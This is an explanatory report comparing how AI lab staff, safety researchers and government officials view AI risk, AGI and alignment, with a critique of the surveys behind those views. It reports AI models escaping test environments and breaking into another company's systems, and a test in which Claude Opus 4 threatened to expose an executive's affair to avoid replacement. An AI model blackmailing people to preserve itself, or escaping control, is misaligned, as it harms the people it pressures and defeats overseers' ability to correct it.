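# How AI Lab Staff, Safety Researchers and Government Officials Understand AI Risk Differently

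## The three groups and the evidence about their views

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses risks that range from fraud and disinformation to the loss of human control over powerful systems. Three groups do most of the work of judging and managing the most serious ones. Employees of a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Safety researchers study how such systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Government officials write and enforce the rules, and they also buy and use the technology. The groups use the same terms, such as artificial general intelligence, alignment and catastrophic risk, but often mean different things by them, and they expect AI to fail in different ways. The size of these differences is harder to establish than the public argument suggests,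 because almost all the evidence comes from volunteers, many of them American, and very little of it comes from asking two groups the same question at once.

### Who belongs to each group

Lab staff are the employees of companies that train frontier models, including engineers, in-house safety teams and executives. Safety researchers are people whose main work is preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether in a non-profit, a university or a company. Most academic AI researchers fall outside that definition because they work on other topics, such as computer vision or language processing. They may have little contact with safety research, yet they make up most of the "AI experts" in several surveys. Officials include legislators, national security and military personnel, regulators, and the staff of government bodies that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

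The three groups overlap. A researcher at Anthropic who looks for deceptive behaviour in the company's models is both a lab employee and a safety researcher, and a scientist at the UK AI Security Institute may do much the same work for the government. People also move between groups. Paul Christiano led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, then founded a safety non-profit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

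Responding to a serious incident would require all three groups. If a model under test got out of its test environment and started acting on other people's computers, the company would hold the model, the logs and the servers, so its staff could stop it and see what it did before anyone else could. Explaining why the model did so would take the specialist judgement of safety researchers. After several incidents of this kind came to light in July and August 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked how anyone outside the companies could distinguish real model behaviour from the effects of badly specified test instructions. Officials can legally compel a company to act, which neither a competing lab nor a researcher can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions one example: on June 12,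 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

Legal authority and technical understanding therefore belong to different groups. The national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that the US government lacks in-house expertise and relies on vendors whose claims it cannot check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that a panel of 272 AI risk experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to both developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies.

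### Why similar expectations help in an emergency

The groups would need what psychologists who study teams call a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, used to explain what is happening and predict what comes next. A shared mental model is the overlap between team members' pictures. *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) describes it as knowledge that lets team members form accurate explanations and expectations of a task, and so coordinate their actions and adapt to one another. Some of that knowledge concerns the task, such as how the equipment works, what a fault looks like and what usually follows. The rest concerns the team, including who knows what and who has the authority to decide.

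The benefit is greatest when there is little time to talk. People with different expectations can normally discuss them and agree on a plan, but in an emergency each person acts on a guess about what the others are thinking. An anaesthetist who sees a patient's blood pressure fall can prepare a drug before the surgeon asks for it, because both interpret the fall the same way. If the surgeon attributed the reading to a faulty sensor, the two would work against each other without either noticing at first.

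DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 independent studies to measure how much this matters. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of about 0.38 between team performance and "team cognition", which covers shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. This corresponds to roughly 14% of the variation in performance between teams, a substantial effect by the standards of the behavioural sciences. However, the studies mostly concern small teams with one goal and one chain of command. A company, a research non-profit and a government agency share neither with each other, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't estimate its strength between institutions.

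The three groups could also agree and still be wrong. *Relationships Among Team Ability Composition, Team Mental Models, and Team Performance* (Edwards et al., 2006) followed 83 two-person teams through training on a complex task. The accuracy of the partners' mental models predicted performance better than how similar those models were. The same could happen with AI. If labs, researchers and officials all expected a dangerous failure to look like a foreign cyberattack, they would respond quickly and together, but they would look for an intruder while a company's own model kept running. One respondent to the national security survey thought the national security community already shared an outdated picture: "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

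Some disagreement is worth keeping because people with the minority view may be the first to notice that the shared view is wrong. The groups can hold different theories of AI, but they have a greater need for similar expectations on questions where someone must act before anyone can confer, such as which observation should trigger a shutdown and who can order one.

### The main surveys

Most of the evidence on what the groups believe comes from seven surveys. The largest, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers AI researchers in general. The team, from University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and asked them, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. A much smaller survey, *Why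 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), tested how well 111 experts knew certain concepts from safety research and machine learning. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short text.

Other projects surveyed people who specialise in risk or forecasting. Saeri and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the panel's earlier answers and reasons before revising their own. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, asks a standing panel for numerical forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. LEAP's ninth wave covered catastrophic risk and also surveyed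 members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival, polled attendees in February 2026 and published the answers of the 59 who consented.

Two surveys included officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conducted theirs for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Of their 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships, once before the release of ChatGPT and once after.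 A dash in the table means that the survey's published summary or methods section gives no response rate.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | No date given | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | 1,090 emails, most to authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | About 10% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners | 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals | 32% |
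| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Summit attendance, then consent to publication | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP wave 9) | May 19 to June 10, 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Standing panel for the experts | – |
| Saeri and colleagues (Delphi) | September to November 2025 | 272 experts in 37 countries; 214 finished all three rounds | Direct emails, referrals, a public sign-up form and professional networks | 20% for emails and referrals (163 of 826) |
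| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June 20 to July 22, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers; 3,718 answered the open question | 99,516 emails to a random selection of paper authors | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |
| Hatz and colleagues | May to June 2022; May to June 2023 | 524, then 504 local elected officials | Random samples from the polling organisation CivicPulse | – |

Only the survey of local officials began with a random sample of people in government. The UCL team also drew its email list at random, but fewer than one in twenty people on it were included in the analysis. IST's rate was higher, but that doesn't make its sample more likely to be representative, because the institute started from its own contacts and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue.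 The summit's sample is the most skewed in this way, because people who doubt that AI threatens humanity rarely attend a conference about it, and some attendees had read memos on the summit's themes before they answered.

People who ignore a survey may also differ in other ways from those who answer it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had not responded to an earlier survey of AI researchers because she generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to make their voices heard.

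The form of the questions matters as much as the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers for asking them to put a probability on human extinction, which they argue hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their own open question has a different weakness, because someone who thinks extinction 10% likely and a flood of disinformation certain could reasonably write "disinformation". The finding that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk therefore reflects what people put first, and is compatible with quite high estimates of the danger. Coding the answers also adds some uncertainty, as Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

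In the Delphi study, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They also saw one another's answers, which helps to clear up misunderstandings but means that the 272 experts' final ratings are not independent. Each local official saw a random part of the questionnaire, including five of fifteen questions on specific policies, so roughly a third of the sample answered each policy question.

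There is some overlap among the people behind the surveys. The IST survey has four authors, two of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. The IST survey's first author, Tkeshelashvili, also co-authored the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors sat on its expert panel. This is not improper, and shared staff can make questions easier to compare, but agreement between these surveys is weaker confirmation than agreement between surveys by unconnected researchers would be.

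The surveys' timing also limits what they can show. LEAP's ninth wave closed two days before the export-control directive of June 12. IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, six days before OpenAI published its account of an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. None of the surveys with known dates collected answers after that disclosure.

### How thin the comparisons are

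No survey has put identical questions to large samples of lab staff, safety researchers and officials, as a proper comparison would require. Field comes closest, with separate average scores for safety researchers, academics and people in industry, but the groups are tiny. The published career shares (66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety research, 8.1% other) do not fit a total of 111 people but do fit 86, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. That total is close to the 87 participants Field counted as reaching the final third of the questionnaire.

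The average scores suggest that the groups who answered were slightly smaller still, with 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14. In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the average by 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

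Three of the nine gaps between safety researchers and industry still look too large to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the standard deviations in the paper puts the threshold at about 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the statement. The three gaps concern whether existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, whether people overstate catastrophic risks, and whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The makeup of the groups is a bigger problem than chance. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and "industry" included any engineer or researcher working on AI or a related field, whether or not they had worked at a frontier company. Respondents also chose a single career label, so a safety researcher at a lab had to choose between safety and industry.

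Larger surveys also combine the groups. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The headline forecasts from the ninth wave give one median for all experts. The Delphi study's main results combine people from AI labs, government agencies, universities and safety organisations. Among the UCL respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, which leaves 23% for companies and the public sector together.

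The evidence on officials is limited. IST's respondents were all based in the United States, and some had left government or never worked there. The local officials in Hatz and colleagues' samples may influence state laws, but they would have little say over a frontier model in an emergency. Most of them did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years. No survey in the table includes a sample of members of Congress, British ministers or the regulators who would handle an incident.

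Differences in wording make surveys hard to compare. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while LEAP's ninth wave defined it as the death of more than 10% of the people alive. An apparent disagreement between the two panels could come entirely from these definitions.

### What stands in for a survey of lab staff

No representative survey of the people who build frontier models appears to exist. One obstacle is that only the employers have complete lists of lab staff. O'Donovan and colleagues had no ready-made list of AI researchers either, so they compiled one from published papers, but that method would miss the many lab employees who publish nothing. Evidence about lab staff's views comes instead from petitions, resignations and anonymous conversations with journalists.

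Petitions record the views of the largest numbers of people. By August 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. That many signatures show that the worry extends beyond a few dissenters. The share of staff who agree is still unknown, because nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign, or why.

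A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. *Why They're Worried* (2023) examined people's reasons for signing the "pause letter", a 2023 call to halt the training of the most powerful models for six months. The researchers emailed 143 early signatories and received contributions from 37, about a quarter, speaking to 21 of them in person. They described their sample as very small and biased.

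A resignation is better evidence of one person's views than of their colleagues'. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future superintelligent systems, left in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities. His criticism is worth taking seriously because he knew the company from the inside and made a personal sacrifice to speak, but it does not show how many colleagues agreed. Journalists' reports from anonymous sources have the same problem and give readers less information, since readers cannot tell whether "several employees" means four people on one team or forty across the company.

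### Hearings and public statements

Legislative hearings put positions on the record, with names and dates, and lying to Congress is a crime. A transcript shows which dangers a legislator chose to raise, what a company was willing to promise, and whether the two sides used a term in the same sense. For example, a senator might ask about "control" and an executive might answer about content filters.

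Hearings are much weaker evidence of what a whole group believes. Committees choose their witnesses, often to represent opposing positions. Members have a few minutes each, aides draft many of the questions, and lawyers help prepare the answers. If nobody raises a topic, it may be because everybody considers it minor or because nobody wants to discuss it in public. Official documents have a similar limitation, because they record what an institution decided but not how many of its staff objected.

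The Pentagon illustrates the gap. Its AI strategy of January 2026 states that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Yet respondents to the IST survey, who answered in confidence, leaned towards caution when weighing speed against safety, and 47% of those with government experience had served in the Department of Defense. These findings are compatible, since many of those respondents have left government, and a sample recruited through a think tank may be more cautious than the department as a whole. Still, the strategy alone would not reveal that some people who know the department well favour caution.

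### How anchoring vignettes would help

Even with better samples, two groups could use the same scale differently. An official and an engineer might both rate the danger of losing control of AI at 4 out of 5, but the official might be thinking of a chatbot that ignores an instruction and the engineer of a system that copies itself to outside servers. Their matching answers would hide a disagreement. People who expect the same events can also choose different numbers to describe them.

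Anchoring vignettes can detect this. Every respondent rates the same few short cases on the scale before rating their own situation or expectation. One case might describe a model that reads a forbidden file during a test and stops when told to. In another, the model carries on after the stop command, and in a third it has copied itself to a machine that its developers cannot reach. If officials rate the first case at 4 and engineers rate it at 2, an official who gives their own expectation a 4 is about as concerned as an engineer who gives theirs a 2. Analysts can then compare where each person's own answer falls relative to the cases, rather than comparing the raw numbers.

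The correction can reverse a result. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that concerned them. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same fictional citizens.

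The method assumes that people apply the scale to the vignettes in the same way as to themselves, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. The second assumption would need care with AI. An engineer who reads that a model "left its test environment" may wonder whether someone misconfigured the network, while an official may picture a deliberate escape. The vignettes would have to state such details, and researchers would have to test them on members of each group to check that the groups understand them in the same way.

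None of the seven surveys offers a comparison of this kind. The Delphi study took a step towards one by listing deaths, dollar losses and other harms for each level of its severity scale, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Vignettes would be most useful for questions like the one in the IST survey that asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread must reflect real disagreement about the future, but respondents may also have pictured different events when they read "outside human control". Readers cannot tell from the published answers how much each contributes.

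## What each group means by AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far surpasses them in nearly every field. Definitions differ on whether to count physical work, whether to compare AI with an ordinary worker or the best living scientist, and whether to measure what a system can do or how much money it can earn. Depending on the definition, AGI arrived several years ago, arrived in 2026 or is still years away.

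### How the companies define AGI

One of the earliest definitions of AGI came from the study of international security. In a 1997 paper, Mark Gubrud described AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes his definition.

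OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether manual work counts.

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI than a mission statement provides, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test changed. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The clause gave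 the two companies opposite interests, because an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations and ended Microsoft's rights.

The clause seems to have ended in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its own licence would run through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in force. One day earlier, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

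By September, then, an OpenAI executive could announce AGI without affecting the company's payments to Microsoft. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether its new model qualifies. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

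Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" to "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. In the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposed testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. He calls a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and regards it as a stage before AGI.

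A 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, as METR summarises it, divides AGI into five levels rather than setting a single threshold. A system at the lowest level, "Emerging", matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, while one at the highest, "Superhuman", outperforms every skilled person. The paper rated the chatbots of the time as "Emerging".

### The definitions behind the surveys

The surveys of safety researchers and officials use their own definitions. Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". The definition comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Field chose it because it is a concrete benchmark that still covers many ideas of superhuman AI.

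The poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer has adopted them. The 90% threshold takes in a good deal of physical labour. One respondent pointed out that construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers probably make up more than a tenth of roles.

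For their survey of national security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems as future AI that would significantly surpass humans in all domains. They specified that these systems would outperform current AI in generality and intelligence, which, read literally, excludes every model that existed when respondents answered.

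### Where AGI ends and superintelligence begins

Some of these definitions of AGI describe what other people would call superintelligence. A system that beats the best human scientists at research, or is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, is well past human level. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the researchers who adopted the term AGI decades ago expected machines to reach human level first and surpass it later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean something closer to superintelligence.

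Generality and level of ability are separate properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas emphasizes generality and argues that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks current models still fall short because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power.

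"Superintelligence" has also acquired a second meaning. In a November 2025 essay, Suleyman described the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. The national security practitioners were asked about systems that surpass people in every domain. An official who understands the word that way could badly misread a company's announcement that it is building superintelligence, and a company could likewise misread an official's call to ban it.

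### Do the best models of December 2026 qualify?

The strongest evidence that they do comes from mathematics. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

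In its November 2026 study *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on ordinary professional tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

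The two bodies of evidence give different verdicts under different definitions:

| Definition | Threshold | Verdict on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, quoted by Musser | An open-ended range of tasks | Met years ago |
| Field | Better at STEM research than the best human scientists | Arguably met in mathematics, unproven elsewhere |
| Amodei | Smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks | Theorem-proving met; independent work doubtful |
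| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not met |
| Summit poll | Could automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | Not met |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human-level in all domains | Not met |
| 2023 Microsoft agreement, traced by Willison | Able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | Not settled by either |
| Suleyman | Turns $100,000 into $1 million online | Not settled by either |

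Whether models qualify is least clear under Field's definition. A human mathematician with this record would rank among the best in history, but STEM research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and judging which results matter. Epoch's findings on research tasks suggest that models are weak in those skills. Proofs alone cannot meet the "all domains" test, because models fail it if they fall short of people in even one domain.

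The threshold in OpenAI's charter has probably not been met, but the evidence is too limited to be sure. Epoch tested one employer's work, and a research group's tasks may be harder or more unusual than most. It also tested public models, while the topology result came from an unreleased one, and stronger internal models might do better on Epoch's tasks. Brockman's view and a sceptic's can both be reasonable readings of the same record. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that the first Astra model did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. An economist might consider that a large step towards the charter's threshold, but Goertzel complained that the model lacked a creative spark.

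### Timelines that look alike

Officials and safety researchers appear to agree about when AGI will come. The median best guess was 2032 among the national security practitioners, most of whom had served in government, and the median at the safety summit was 2033. Of the practitioners, 80% expected AGI by 2035, and 73% of the summit respondents gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by then.

However, the groups were predicting the dates of different events. Several summit respondents noted that physical jobs had made their estimates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. If everyone had made that adjustment, the summit median would fall between 2030 and 2032. The practitioners' definition doesn't mention manual work, but it requires human-level ability in all domains rather than in 90% of roles, which could make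 their dates later. The two effects may not cancel out, so the one-year gap is weak evidence of how closely the groups agree.

Question wording also had a large effect in an earlier survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were almost 70 years apart.

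Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and suggest that the overlap reflects a leap in capability large enough for different groups to recognise. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the two forecasts they cite is for the first "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than human-level intelligence in all domains.

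Views on superintelligence are even harder to compare, because the published summit results include no date for it from safety leaders. The practitioners' median date for the transition from AGI to ASI was 2038, and the median gap between the two was five years. Twenty respondents thought the transition would never happen.

Technical researchers disagree even about whether current methods can reach AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that they can, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. On the first statement, the few safety researchers averaged 3.57 out of 5, while people in industry averaged 2.29. Respondents were judging whether AI could surpass the best human scientists, and they answered before the mathematical results of 2026, so some would probably answer differently now.

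For lab staff, the available dates come from company leaders' public statements and tend to be early. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and Brockman thinks AGI is already here. Both lead companies that raise money on the promise of such systems, and their views may not be typical of their employees.

### How members of Congress talk about AGI

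A 2024 Senate hearing shows legislators picking up the term AGI from company insiders. That September, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from former insiders including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Toner testified that the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public was over AGI, because leading companies treated building it as an entirely serious goal. She said some people in those companies thought it might be one to three years away. Saunders used the definition in OpenAI's charter. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, repeated the one-to-three-year estimate and said that AGI was no longer science fiction.

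By June 2025, members of Congress were raising the subject themselves. At a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act", which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with laws that apply to humans. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country's loss of control could create an independent "AGI or ASI actor" that the whole world would have to deal with.

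The definition of AGI would determine which systems Krishnamoorthi's proposed act covers. The act would cover every major chatbot if AGI arrived with the first capable language models, but nothing yet under the summit's definition. A company could also avoid its duties simply by maintaining that its model wasn't AGI.

Most members of Congress have been much less vocal. In January 2026 one researcher used a language model with web search to collect every member's public statements on AI. A second model then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how concerned they were about threats to humanity's existence, and how much they focused on competition with China. Only about 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. They came from both parties, though the members most concerned about human survival were mostly Democrats. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, the first model found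 no substantial quotes about AI.

These results are a rough guide at best. A member without public quotes may have strong private views or rely on a well-informed aide. The researcher checked the quotes published in the summary and spot-checked some of the scores, but described the scores as noisy. The classification is also generous. The summary names 21 members as taking AGI seriously, but quotes only four of them using the term or its abbreviation. It includes Representative Dan Crenshaw because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. It includes Representative Eric Burlison because he said AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, a view that doesn't require any familiarity with AGI. The results therefore probably overstate how many members had thought about AGI specifically, at least in their public statements up to January.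 They also predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some members' minds.

### Whether officials need the term

In their open answers to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a vocal minority of national security practitioners rejected AGI and ASI as a way of organising policy. One argued that improving national security capabilities does not depend on any judgement about how likely AGI is. Others accused companies of manipulating the definitions "to create hype for investment". The history of OpenAI's definition gives this accusation some support. Its AGI threshold, once worth about $100 billion, was being called a "spiritual concept" within months of losing its contractual force. Siegler, a technology columnist, now calls AGI a marketing term.

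Yet plans that depend on a future level of AI need some name for it. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. This commitment could matter a great deal in a race between companies, but nobody can hold OpenAI to it without knowing what counts as AGI. If Brockman is right that AGI has already arrived, it is unclear whether the commitment still applies.

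Naming a specific ability often works better than asking whether a model is AGI. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release of the first Astra model to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach this level. The company did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI, and an official who considers the term meaningless could still check whether a model had reached the threshold.

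Specific thresholds also leave a gap, because they cover only the dangers someone anticipated. A model could stay below every listed threshold and still be able to replace a large share of a government's analysts or a company's researchers. To plan for that, officials could follow the summit's approach and state what share of which jobs a system can do, and at what cost. They would still have to agree on the number, but labs and safety researchers could then test the same claim.

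## What each group means by alignment, safety and loss of control

A law requiring AGI to be "aligned" would leave developers unsure what to do, even if everyone agreed on which systems count as AGI. Safety researchers usually call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Officials have also wanted AI to obey the law, share human values or avoid political bias, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing another. "Safety" and "loss of control" also each have several meanings, and which one a rule uses affects which failures it would cover.

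### Four senses of alignment

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrated the technical sense at the June 2025 hearing where Representative Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act. He described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company (transcript in House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark presented this as a case of AI taking actions that its creators did not intend. Alignment in the technical sense concerns only whether a model does what someone intends, so a model that skilfully helped its user commit fraud would be aligned with that user, although few people would call the result good.

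Some companies now publish their intentions, so alignment can also mean following the developer's written rules. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved away from a simple list of rules when it rewrote the document in January 2026. The constitution has more than 20,000 words. A Lawfare podcast with its primary author, Amanda Askell, discussed why Anthropic preferred virtue ethics, which emphasises good character and judgement, to rigid rules.

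Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if they can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A Claude model and a Microsoft model could behave differently in the same situation even if each followed its developer's document perfectly.

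Krishnamoorthi's proposal that AGI should share human values and obey the law relies on a third sense. By AGI he meant AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". Obeying the law is easier to define precisely than sharing human values. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, by legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, discusses a test under which an AI agent breaks a law if a human taking the same action would have broken it. The test doesn't work for laws written specifically for AI, because a human could not break them.

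"Human values" are much harder to define, and Krishnamoorthi did not say whose values he meant. At the same hearing, Clark said that the Chinese company DeepSeek tests its models "for alignment with CCP [Chinese Communist Party] doctrine". Krishnamoorthi clearly did not want that kind of alignment, but a law that mentions only human values would not exclude it, because party officials' values are also human values.

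The fourth sense is freedom from political bias. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's executive order of July 23, doesn't use the word "alignment", but it addresses the same question of which values a model should have. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. As an example of the problem, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, when users asked for images.

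The order lets developers build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them, and vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications. A company that published its model's values might therefore comply without making the model neutral in any deeper sense. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models was "unworkable", but the order is less strict than his criticism implies.

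### A model that declines a lawful order

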